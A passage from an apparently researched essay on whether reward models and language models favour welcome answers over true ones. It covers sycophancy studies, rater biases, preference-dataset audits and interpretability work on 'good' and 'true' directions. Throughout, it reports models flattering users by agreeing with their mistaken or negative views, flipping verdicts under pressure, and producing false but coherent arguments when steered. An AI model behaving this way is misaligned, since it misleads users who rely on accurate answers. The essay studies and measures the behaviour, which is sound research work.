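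Evidence about emotion is more ambiguous. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for warmth. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when users stated false beliefs, and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed emotion. A user's feelings don't change the correct answer to a factual question, so any extra effect of emotion would suggest a tendency to please. But emotion widened the gap by only 1.1 points, and the gap was already 6.8 points on the plain questions.

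None of these experiments used a reward model, so it is still unclear which explanation fits the five reward models above. A tester could find out by having them score the same answers after the same claim is attributed to the user, a neighbour and a textbook, and again after the user expresses a wish without making a claim. The effect on training would be similar under either explanation, because the policy would get more reward for repeating the user's mistakes whether the reward model favours agreement with the user or with any claim in the prompt.

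### Users who expect the worst

Sycophancy favours bad news when the user expects the worst. It is easy to mistake for an aversion to bad news because, in the typical example, the user hopes for something and is told that it is so. The invented reward model from the crossed test had an accuracy effect of 1.4 and a valence effect of 0.8. Here it also has an agreement effect of 1.0, and the patient says what they expect the pathology report to mean.

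| Report | Patient expects | Lead of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | No cancer | 1.4 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.4 |
| Malignant | Cancer | 1.4 − 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.6 |
| Benign | No cancer | 1.4 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.2 |
| Benign | Cancer | 1.4 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.2 |

The false reassurance gets the higher score only in the first row, where the good news is also what the patient expects. A tester who used only optimistic patients would measure a valence effect of (3.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.8, more than twice the real one. With only pessimistic patients, the result would be (1.2 − 1.6) / 2 = −0.2, and the reward model would appear to score bad news higher. Averaging over both kinds of patient gives the correct 0.8.

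Existing sycophancy results don't separate users who hold frightening misconceptions from users who hold hopeful ones. Many of the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used are frightening, such as that vaccines are dangerous, that Wi-Fi radiation can cause cancer or that reading in the dark makes people go blind. Agreeing with these users gives them bad news, while correcting them brings relief. Other misconceptions are hopeful, such as that celery juice can cure autoimmune disorders. A reward model that is averse to bad news should side with the user about the celery juice and correct the user about the vaccines. Sharma and colleagues grouped their results by difficulty, so the published averages can't show whether this happened. Anyone could sort the misconceptions by valence and run the test again on current reward models. The rates in *One Bias After Another* are even less informative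 about bad news, because most of its questions are about subjects like arithmetic, where no option is good or bad for anyone.

Assistants can be sycophantic by agreeing with a user's negative view. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. In one example, Claude 2 assessed a correct argument that the Sun is white when seen from space. It called the argument strong when the user liked it, but said it rested on a flawed premise when the user disliked it. Shapira and colleagues ran a test using moral dilemmas in which the model had first judged the person not at fault. Under pressure from the user, Llama changed its verdict to "at fault" in 33% of cases and Qwen in 54%.

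Two benchmarks from 2026 deal with pessimistic users. *CompanionBench* (2026), which grades AI companions, gives the example of a user who feels destined to be alone forever. It treats a reply that agrees as sycophantic and ranks it below one that coldly lists the user's achievements. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), which covers conversations about eating disorders, rates agreement with a user's distorted view of themselves as high risk and generic reassurance as medium risk, so it doesn't simply favour cheerfulness. Both are scoring guides for assistants' replies, and neither fits the crossed test well, because nobody knows whether a person will always be alone. A test of reward models would need pessimistic users who ask questions with definite answers, and no such test appears to have been published.

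Pessimistic users also show that "what the user wants to hear" can mean either the answer they expect or the answer they hope for. A patient who fears cancer expects to hear that they have it but hopes to hear that they don't. Agreeing with the patient is sycophantic in the usual sense, but it gives them bad news. A reward model that is averse to bad news should therefore favor the answer the patient hopes for.

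This makes the experiment with wishes more relevant to bad news than the ones with beliefs. When a user writes that they really want the answer to be B, B becomes good news for that user, while the question, the options and the truth stay the same. Qwen's high rate of giving in to wishes is therefore some evidence that desirability can override accuracy, at least in one small assistant. However, B is good news only because the user says they want it, and a model that has learned to grant wishes won't necessarily avoid the word "malignant".

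A similar test on reward models could use the match report, without anything that resembles an instruction. The user would say which team they support, give no opinion about the result and ask who won. If "City won" outscores the false answer by less when the user supports Rovers, the reward model is marking down a true answer because it is bad news for the user.

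## What human labels teach

A reward model that favours welcome answers learned to do so from the labels on its preference pairs or from the language model it was built on. Labels could have this effect in three ways. Raters who can't check the facts may judge an answer by how it feels, and even those who know the facts may prefer a comforting answer. When raters reject harmful responses, words for terrible things may also appear mostly in the rejected ones, so the reward model may learn to penalise those words wherever they occur.

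### Raters who can't check the facts

Suppose many raters compare "It's cancer" with "It isn't cancer" after reading a long, technical pathology report. Of these raters, 60% understand the report and choose the true answer. The other 40% guess, and their guesses go to the reassuring answer 70% of the time. The true answer then wins with probability

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 if the report is malignant

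0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 if the report is benign.

A reward model that reproduces these choices scores the true answer 0.94 points above the false one after the malignant report and 1.99 points above it after the benign report. This is a valence effect of about 0.5, even though no rater in this example prefers a comforting falsehood to a truth they recognise. If fewer than about 29% of the raters understood the malignant report, the group would choose the false reassurance more often than the diagnosis, and the reward model would rank it higher.

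The 70% is an assumption with little direct evidence behind it. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study made more mistakes on harder misconceptions, but that doesn't show that their mistakes tended towards good news.

Raters could also lean towards undesirable answers. Hilbig (2009) found that people judge more negative information to be more true. *Negative Is True Here and Now* gives the example of a weather forecast. People are more likely to believe a forecast of a 20% chance of bad weather than one of an 80% chance of good weather, even though the two are equivalent. A rater with this tendency who had to guess would favour "It's cancer".

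However, the effect may come more from negation, meaning words such as "not", than from bad content. *Negative or Negated, Thus True?* describes five studies that separated the two. They found some evidence that both make a statement seem truer, but the effect of negation was more stable. One plausible reason is that negated claims are often more likely to be true. For example, "It isn't cancer" is true of a cyst, a bruise and a harmless lump of fat.

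Reassurance is often phrased as a negation, as in "It isn't cancer" or "Nothing is broken". If negation itself makes a statement believable, raters who are guessing would lean towards good news in these cases and towards bad news in "The cancer hasn't gone". These experiments also compared two wordings of the same fact, whereas raters often have to choose between contradictory claims.

### Disliking the messenger

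A rater can believe bad news and still dislike whoever delivers it. In eleven experiments, John, Blunden and Liu (2019, *Shooting the Messenger*) found that people dislike innocent bearers of bad news. In one experiment, the news was the result of a random drawing, which the messenger could not have influenced. John and colleagues also found that participants who disliked the messenger tended to believe that the messenger meant them harm. Participants disliked the messenger less when they learned that the messenger had good motives.

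If this carries over to AI assistants, a reply that reports a malignant result with evident concern should lose fewer votes than a blunt one. It would be reasonable for raters to prefer tact, but a false reassurance would avoid the dislike altogether. The effect is probably weaker for crowd workers, because the bad news in a stranger's pathology report is not about them.

In 1970, the psychologists Rosen and Tesser described a related tendency, the reluctance to pass on bad news, which they called the MUM effect. This would affect people who write example answers for training more than raters who choose between finished ones. If writers soften or omit bad news, the model has fewer plain statements of it to learn from.

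People may lean towards bad news when deciding which answer is true and towards good news when deciding which answer they like, so these findings don't show a general human preference for good news. The tendency that ends up in the labels could therefore depend on what developers ask raters to judge.

### People who prefer to be told they are right

The best evidence that people reward comfort comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute, for example over household responsibilities, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The disputes came from an online forum whose users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. In the third, 800 participants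 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

Participants rated the approving replies higher in all three experiments, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point quality scale. They also trusted the approving assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

One of the experiments with imagined disputes also varied the style of the replies, making some sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The verdict changed the quality ratings by 0.64 points, but style had no significant effect on them. The participants seem to have responded to hearing that they were in the right, not to a friendly tone. Hearing this is good news for someone who was unsure, so the result is closer to an effect of content valence than most findings on sycophancy are.

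The comparison has some weaknesses as a model of preference labelling. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, whereas a rater compares two, and the study had no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain in their preprint that they instructed the disapproving GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the participant described. They had asked for ambiguous disputes, so some participants presumably received unfair criticism and were right to rate it low.

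It is also unclear whether participants knew they were choosing comfort. In their written comments, they mentioned the assistant's objectivity about as often when it had flattered them as when it had criticised them. Many may have mistaken approval for an honest assessment, which would make them more like the raters who couldn't understand the pathology report. A tester could check by giving raters the facts before they choose, to see whether they still prefer the false reassurance when they know it is false. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery, but they did not test this.

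In three existing preference datasets, raters judging personal advice seem to have rewarded gentle wording more than agreement with the user. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice from these datasets. The preferred responses more often validated the user's feelings and used indirect language, but they were not significantly more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

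### An audit of three preference datasets

Agreement should be rewarded when the user is right, so a dataset that favours agreement doesn't necessarily teach sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this when they audited three datasets of human choices. For HH-RLHF, crowd workers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing models on a public website. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

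The grader, Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then rated each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses only in conversations where the user made a claim.

| Dataset | Preferred response more validating | Equal | Less validating | Margin |
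|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. When the responses differed, the more validating one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 59% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 0.36 points.

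The margin also depended on whether the user was right.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the idea that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. The HH-RLHF column fits this conclusion well, but Chatbot Arena fits it less well because its largest margin in this breakdown is for invalid moral claims. That figure may be imprecise, since the published groups can contain as few as 101 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points.

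They also counted responses that agreed with a user they should have corrected. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred response had this fault in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response had it in 6.4%. The difference is small mainly because the two responses differed in this respect in only about 15% of pairs. In those pairs, the only ones that can show how raters treat the fault, raters preferred the wrongly agreeing response 58% of the time. The figure was 55% in Chatbot Arena and about 50% in Community Alignment.

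Raters were harsher on the opposite mistake, wrongly challenging the user. When only one response in a Chatbot Arena pair did this, it lost 74% of the time. A reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones would learn from both patterns to score agreement higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly argue that if a dataset contains many valid claims, its labels can favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to favor agreement in general.

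The true margins may be somewhat larger than the published ones, because random grading errors shrink a margin towards zero. When two other language models graded the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which response was more validating for only 54% to 61% of pairs. All three graders still found a positive margin in every dataset.

In Chatbot Arena, the margin was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5). Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF workers were playing a role, so perhaps people want validation more when the outcome affects them. The datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

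A second experiment tested the effect of grading instructions directly, using an AI judge instead of human raters. Claude Opus wrote instructions for rewarding 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, and its task did not mention sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained copies of a small language model on the judge's scores. Copies trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to promote the opposites. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

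The audit measured agreement, not good news, so it can't show whether raters penalise bad news. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train a reward model on the labels to see what it would learn.

### Harmful words and harmless answers

Harmlessness labels can teach a reward model to score a false answer above a true one, even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose the word "overdose" appears in exactly one response in each of 100 pairs. That response encourages an overdose and loses in 90 pairs, and accurately reports one and wins in the other 10. A reward model that deducts 2.2 points for the word, whatever the context, correctly predicts that responses containing it win 10% of the time. If the model also adds 1.4 points for accuracy, the true answer "She died of an overdose" scores 0.8 points below a false answer that names a gentler cause.

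A reward model that uses context could learn to tell the two uses apart, but it needs enough pairs in which labelers preferred an accurate description. The penalty for harmful content can also outweigh other qualities. In the reward model that Revel and colleagues studied, the coefficient for harmlessness was almost twice that for helpfulness.

Some labels may themselves confuse describing with endorsing. Gligorić and colleagues quote a typical hate-speech annotation question about whether a text contains rude, hateful or aggressive language. A reply that repeats an insult to reject it contains such language, so an annotator who takes the question literally will mark the reply as hateful.

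Their analysis of classifiers shows which words cause the confusion. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the rebuttals to hate speech about Jewish people, but only 1.2% of those about women. This resembles the low scores that Christian and colleagues found for the names of some groups. Among replies to false claims about vaccines, those containing "mRNA", "vaccine" or "gene therapy" were more likely to be misclassified, while those with strong words of rejection, such as "fake" or "lies", were less likely to be. "Please" was also more common in the misclassified replies, so polite corrections may have been misclassified more often than angry ones.

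GPT-4 flagged 25% of the misinformation rebuttals that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, possibly because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. Strong words of rejection made rebuttals less likely to be flagged, but a plain report of a death or an assault would usually lack such words.

GPT-4 distinguished use from mention much better when Gligorić and colleagues gave it a definition of the two, some examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of rebuttals it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of harmful posts it caught also fell, by about 2.4 percentage points in each case. Zhang and colleagues found the problem in newer classifiers too, but neither study shows how often a reward model makes this mistake or how often harmlessness labels cause it.

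A comparison by Gligorić and colleagues suggests that preference labels are not the only cause. A version of GPT-3.5 that they describe as not having gone through RLHF flagged 26% of the rebuttals to hate speech, compared with 11% for the ChatGPT version. The two versions may differ in other ways, but the one without RLHF clearly showed the confusion.

### A leaning that comes before the labels

Sycophancy also appears before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it at successive stages of training in three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The models learned first from large amounts of text, then from example answers, and then from preference pairs. Before preference training, each model's score on each of three sycophancy benchmarks was already at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in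 four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

The labels may still be partly responsible. In the preference data for all three models, the preferred responses leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. Larger commercial models, which had gone through preference training themselves, also wrote many of the example answers. Human labels could therefore have influenced the small models indirectly, and Yang and colleagues could not rule this out. Still, a reward model built on an already sycophantic language model could start out with the same leaning before it is trained on any labels.

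Yang and colleagues compared the training data by finding a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measuring how strongly different texts produced it. The datasets that produced it most strongly were all collections of example answers, and they tended to contain cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". Those that produced it least were drier and more factual. Either sycophantic text tends to be cheerful, or the pattern Yang and colleagues identified as sycophancy also responds to pleasant wording.

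## Whether models represent "good" and "true" separately

The language model underlying a reward model may also mix up pleasantness and truth. The cheerful wording in the data that Yang and colleagues linked to sycophancy is only indirect evidence of this. A more direct approach is to examine how language models internally represent good things and true things.

### Directions and steering

As a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To look for a concept, they feed the model contrasting texts, such as true and false statements, and find the direction in which the two sets of points differ. Projecting a new point onto that direction gives a single number for its position along it. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a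 multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, then seeing how its output changes. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that several ways of fitting a sentiment direction to film reviews gave almost the same direction.

A reward model's score is usually a projection too. If h is the list of activations at the end of an answer, the final layer computes

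score = w · h + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose that making an answer true moves h by one unit in direction t, and making its news good moves h by one unit in direction g. Then the accuracy effect is w · t and the valence effect is w · g.

If t and g are the same direction, the accuracy and valence effects are equal whatever w is, and training can separate them only by changing the earlier layers. If the directions are 50 degrees apart, weights that point along t produce a valence effect 0.64 times as large as the accuracy effect. Weights at right angles to g would reward truth alone, but training is unlikely to find them unless the preference pairs include enough unwelcome truths.

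### The valence-assent axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that language models use largely the same direction to judge what is good and what is true. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers. They gave it 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to support or oppose each one, or to rate its support from 0 to 9.

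They chose 134 of these statements so that the model supported about half, then computed the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. They focused on layer 28, where the two answer formats gave the most similar directions. In that layer, the component accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision.

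Lu and colleagues then derived two more axes in the same way. For the valence axis, the model classified 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For the truth axis, it judged 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", as right or wrong. The words' positions on the valence axis had a correlation of 0.96 with their positions on the original axis, and the statements' positions on the truth axis had a correlation of 0.995 with theirs. Lu and colleagues named the original axis the valence-assent axis.

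Steering the model along this axis changed its judgments well beyond the value statements. Steering toward "support" made the model rate news headlines as more positive. When the prompt offered two words without other context, the same steering made the model favour the pleasant one, but it had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

Steering also produced false arguments. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards a wrong answer and asked it to reason first, it justified putting "ice" before "house" by writing that i comes before h. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and their shared biological group when pushed towards "yes".

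Another language model, DeepSeek R1, graded the arguments. On 30 factual questions, the fitted results imply that the strongest steering against the truth multiplied the odds of a false but coherent argument, relative to a sound one, by about 19. For alphabetical order, the factor was about 11. Correct arguments followed by a contradictory answer also became more common, so steering seems to affect the answer directly as well as through the argument.

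Lu and colleagues repeated the work on seven more models, for a total of eight, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Steering shifted value and sentiment judgments in all of them and made false but coherent arguments more likely. Five of the eight models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so the results are not eight independent confirmations.

### How much the axes overlap

The correlations of 0.96 and 0.995 exaggerate the overlap because they compare the positions of items along the axes, not the axes themselves. If "right" and "wrong" items form two well-separated groups, very different axes can put them in nearly the same order. Similarly, height and shoe size are different measurements, but they are almost perfectly correlated in a room of toddlers and basketball players.

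Lu and colleagues also compared the axes directly. The first two columns of numbers in this table show the correlation between the valence-assent axis and each of the other axes. The last two show how well an alphabet statement's position predicted the model's answer and the truth, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Valence axis | Truth axis | Predicts own answer | Predicts truth |
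|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.51 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.938 | 0.999 |

Two random directions in such a large space would have a correlation near zero, so the overlap is real. But each comparison is with the valence-assent axis, and Lu and colleagues don't report how the valence and truth axes compare with each other. Two axes that have correlations of 0.56 and 0.64 with a third could have any correlation with each other from about −0.28 to 0.99, so the directions for "good" and "true" in the main model could be nearly the same or unrelated.

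### Saying yes

The axis may mostly encode whether the model is about to say yes. The favourable answer is "support" for the value statements, "right" for the alphabet statements and "positive" for the words, so a favourable verdict could be what the tasks have in common. In seven of the eight models, positions along the axis predicted the model's own answer better than they predicted the truth. Gemma 2 9B got only 51% of the alphabet statements right, but the positions predicted its answers perfectly. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a signal for assent, and expect it to have little influence on a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which doesn't ask the model to accept or reject anything.

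Assent doesn't easily explain the choice between pleasant and unpleasant words, because there was no claim to accept. But some of the pairs, such as "correct" and "incorrect", were words of approval. If steering shifted the choice between "gain" and "loss" as much as it shifted the choice within those pairs, that would be better evidence that valence is involved. Anyone could check this with the data Lu and colleagues have published.

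In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities, a task that doesn't involve judging whether a claim is true. Adding a direction for "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, enough for the model to choose it about 77% of the time over an activity that was previously an even match. A direction for "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. But pleasantness is a reasonable basis for choosing an activity, so this isn't a case of the model confusing "good" with "true".

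Questions where "yes" is bad news would separate the two explanations. A tester could steer the model towards support and ask whether a lump is malignant. This should make "yes" more likely if the axis represents assent, and "no" more likely if it represents valence. No published reply to Lu and colleagues appears to report this test. The result matters for reward models because only a bias towards valence would consistently favour reassurance.

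*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) provides some support for the assent explanation. Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct an opinion, asked whether it agreed, and then did the same with the opposite opinion. The model often agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Buchan then took the average difference between the model's activations when it agreed and when it disagreed, and used it to steer the model towards disagreement. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, but agreement with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%. A general yes-or-no direction can therefore produce false answers without any preference for good news.

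### Separate directions for truth

Other researchers have found directions for truth that are at least partly distinct from those for yes and no. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of open models as they read statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier trained on plain statements reversed the labels of negated ones, so it would label "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false. By the middle layers, it classified both kinds well.

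Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions from the two formats were almost at right angles. Lu and colleagues' truth axis came from prompts that required a verdict of "right" or "wrong", so it may not match the direction that represents truth when a model processes a statement without being asked to judge it. A score-only reward model scores a finished answer, usually without any request for a verdict, so the bare statements are arguably the closer comparison. But sentences about the locations of cities contain no good or bad news, so Poulis and colleagues separated truth from negation but not from valence.

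*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that truth classifiers trained on one kind of statement usually worked on others, across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies. Training on all of these kinds together restored strong performance, which suggests that models have a general truth direction alongside narrower ones. A true ethical statement can describe something bad, as in "Torture is cruel," so the classifiers' success on ethics is not evidence that the models confuse good with true. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found separate directions for truth and sycophancy in Gemma 3. Steering along the truth direction made answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from giving in to the user, while steering along the sycophancy direction did the reverse.

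Steering can also be misleading about what a direction represents. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a fixed vector meant to favour correct answers favoured wrong ones whenever the model had initially given the wrong answer more probability. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that a linear map could recover the true value of a yes-or-no fact perfectly from a trained Gemma model's activations, but adding the corresponding direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

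Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, studied a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones as a language model moved through a maze described in text. They tested whether the model relied on this direction by removing it as well as adding it. In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction changed 3.8% of the moves, compared with at most 1% for unrelated directions of the same size. But the model moved differently after a warning of a bad outcome than after news of a good one, and removing the direction barely reduced that difference. Since a model can respond to a direction without depending on it, and Lu and colleagues only added their axis, it is not clear how much their models' ordinary judgments of truth depend on that axis.

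Models may not represent good and bad news along a single axis. *Negative Before Positive* copied activations from one prompt into the run of another in three small models. The effect of bad news peaked 14% to 27% of the way through the layers, and the effect of good news peaked at 53% to 66%. Lu and colleagues took their axes from a single layer per model, on average 59% of the way through, so those axes may capture good news better than bad.

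### Morality, grammar and price

In a more everyday form of confusion, one quality would influence a model's rating of another. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested for this with 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication. Each sentence had four versions with increasingly bad grammar, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. Two groups of people rated them, one for morality and one for grammar, and the correlation between the average ratings was only 0.05.

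The same correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the 7B model gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water, although both sentences are perfectly grammatical.

The models' moral ratings closely matched people's and were almost unrelated to grammar, but their grammar ratings were distorted because they reflected morality as well as grammar.

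Cho and colleagues also made 68 sentences in which an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, ranged from cheap to expensive. This table gives the correlation of each model's grammar and price ratings with what they should measure, and with people's moral ratings, which should not affect them.

| Model | Grammar ratings: human grammar | Grammar ratings: human morality | Price ratings: actual price | Price ratings: human morality |
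|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The closed models did not show the grammar effect, but some of the smaller ones, including GPT-5.4 nano, still showed the price effect. The price effect is harder to interpret because a reasonable estimate of the economic value of a sentence about a kidney donation and a watch could include the kidney. People did not rate the sentences for price, so it is unknown whether they would have shown the same effect.

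Cho and colleagues tested whether rarity explained the grammar effect, since sentences about terrible acts and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual. When they chose versions with similar perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) at every level of grammar, the correlation for Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.40.

The activations also showed this overlap. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along a morality direction correlated with their positions along a grammar direction at 0.75. Morality and price correlated positively in early layers but strongly negatively (−0.80) in layer 17, which doesn't fit the simple idea that everything good shares one direction.

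To test whether moral information was causing the errors, Cho and colleagues tried to cancel the morality direction while the models rated grammar and price. Removing it once gave unreliable results in their checks, so they subtracted it twice, which reverses each activation's position along that direction. In some middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this brought the grammar ratings closer to people's. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. But the same intervention also reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68.

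Models that had only been pretrained also showed the overlap in their activations, so human preference labels aren't needed to produce it. Cho and colleagues suspect it comes from the many uses of "good" and similar words in ordinary text. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found a milder overlap among six kinds of moral value, such as care and fairness. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.26 for the moral values and 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts.

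None of this tests truth, and a model that lets morality affect its grammar ratings might still judge facts correctly. But the task closely resembles that of a generative judge with a single criterion, and the unwanted influence came from how good or bad the described act was. A version that tested accuracy would use true and false statements about good and bad events and ask the model to rate only whether each is true.

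### What reward models keep from their base models

A 2026 study by Christian and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that preference training removes any such confusion, because the reward models in it kept other traits of the language models they were built from. Llama-based and Gemma-based models differed in how they ranked words about achievement and relationships, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43. If both sets of rankings followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would put the average of one group above about two-thirds of the other.

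Those reward models had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking.

In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs. Even then, reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others. Two reward models from another team kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, so full training might remove more of the gap.

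The same difference was already present in the probabilities that the base models gave to words. To express it as a reward, Christian and colleagues used a standard result about RLHF. If training with reward r turns model 1 into model 2, then

P₂(answer) is proportional to P₁(answer) × exp(β × r),

where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. Taking logarithms gives

r = (1/β) × log(P₂ / P₁) + c(x),

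where c(x) is again a constant that depends only on the prompt. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second.

The raw ratio can be huge for words that both models are very unlikely to produce, so Christian and colleagues multiplied log(P₂ / P₁) by the average of the two probabilities. They then compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on a prompt to name the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" had the highest implicit reward (0.50), and "Love" had the lowest of any word (−0.39). "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tried.

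These are preferences for some good things over others, not for good things over true ones. But if a base model represents "good" and "true" in overlapping directions, the overlap could plausibly survive preference training in the same way.

### Testing truth against valence in a reward model

No published study appears to have compared truth and valence inside a reward model. The crossed test could do this with little extra work, by recording the activations that enter the final layer as well as the scores. Let d be the activations for the true answer minus those for the false answer after the malignant report, and let e be the same difference after the benign report. Then

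t = (d + e) / 2 and g = (e − d) / 2

are the directions for truth and good news in these prompts. Because the final layer is a projection, w · t is exactly the accuracy effect and w · g is exactly the valence effect.

If t and g point in similar directions, the earlier layers represent truth and good news in similar ways, and a final layer that rewards one will tend to reward the other. If t and g are nearly at right angles and w · g is still large, the final layer rewards good news independently of truth, and the preference labels are the more likely cause. Calculating t and g for the base model would show whether any overlap existed before preference training. Like the scores, g would include any effect of wording.

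## What training on such scores does to a model's answers

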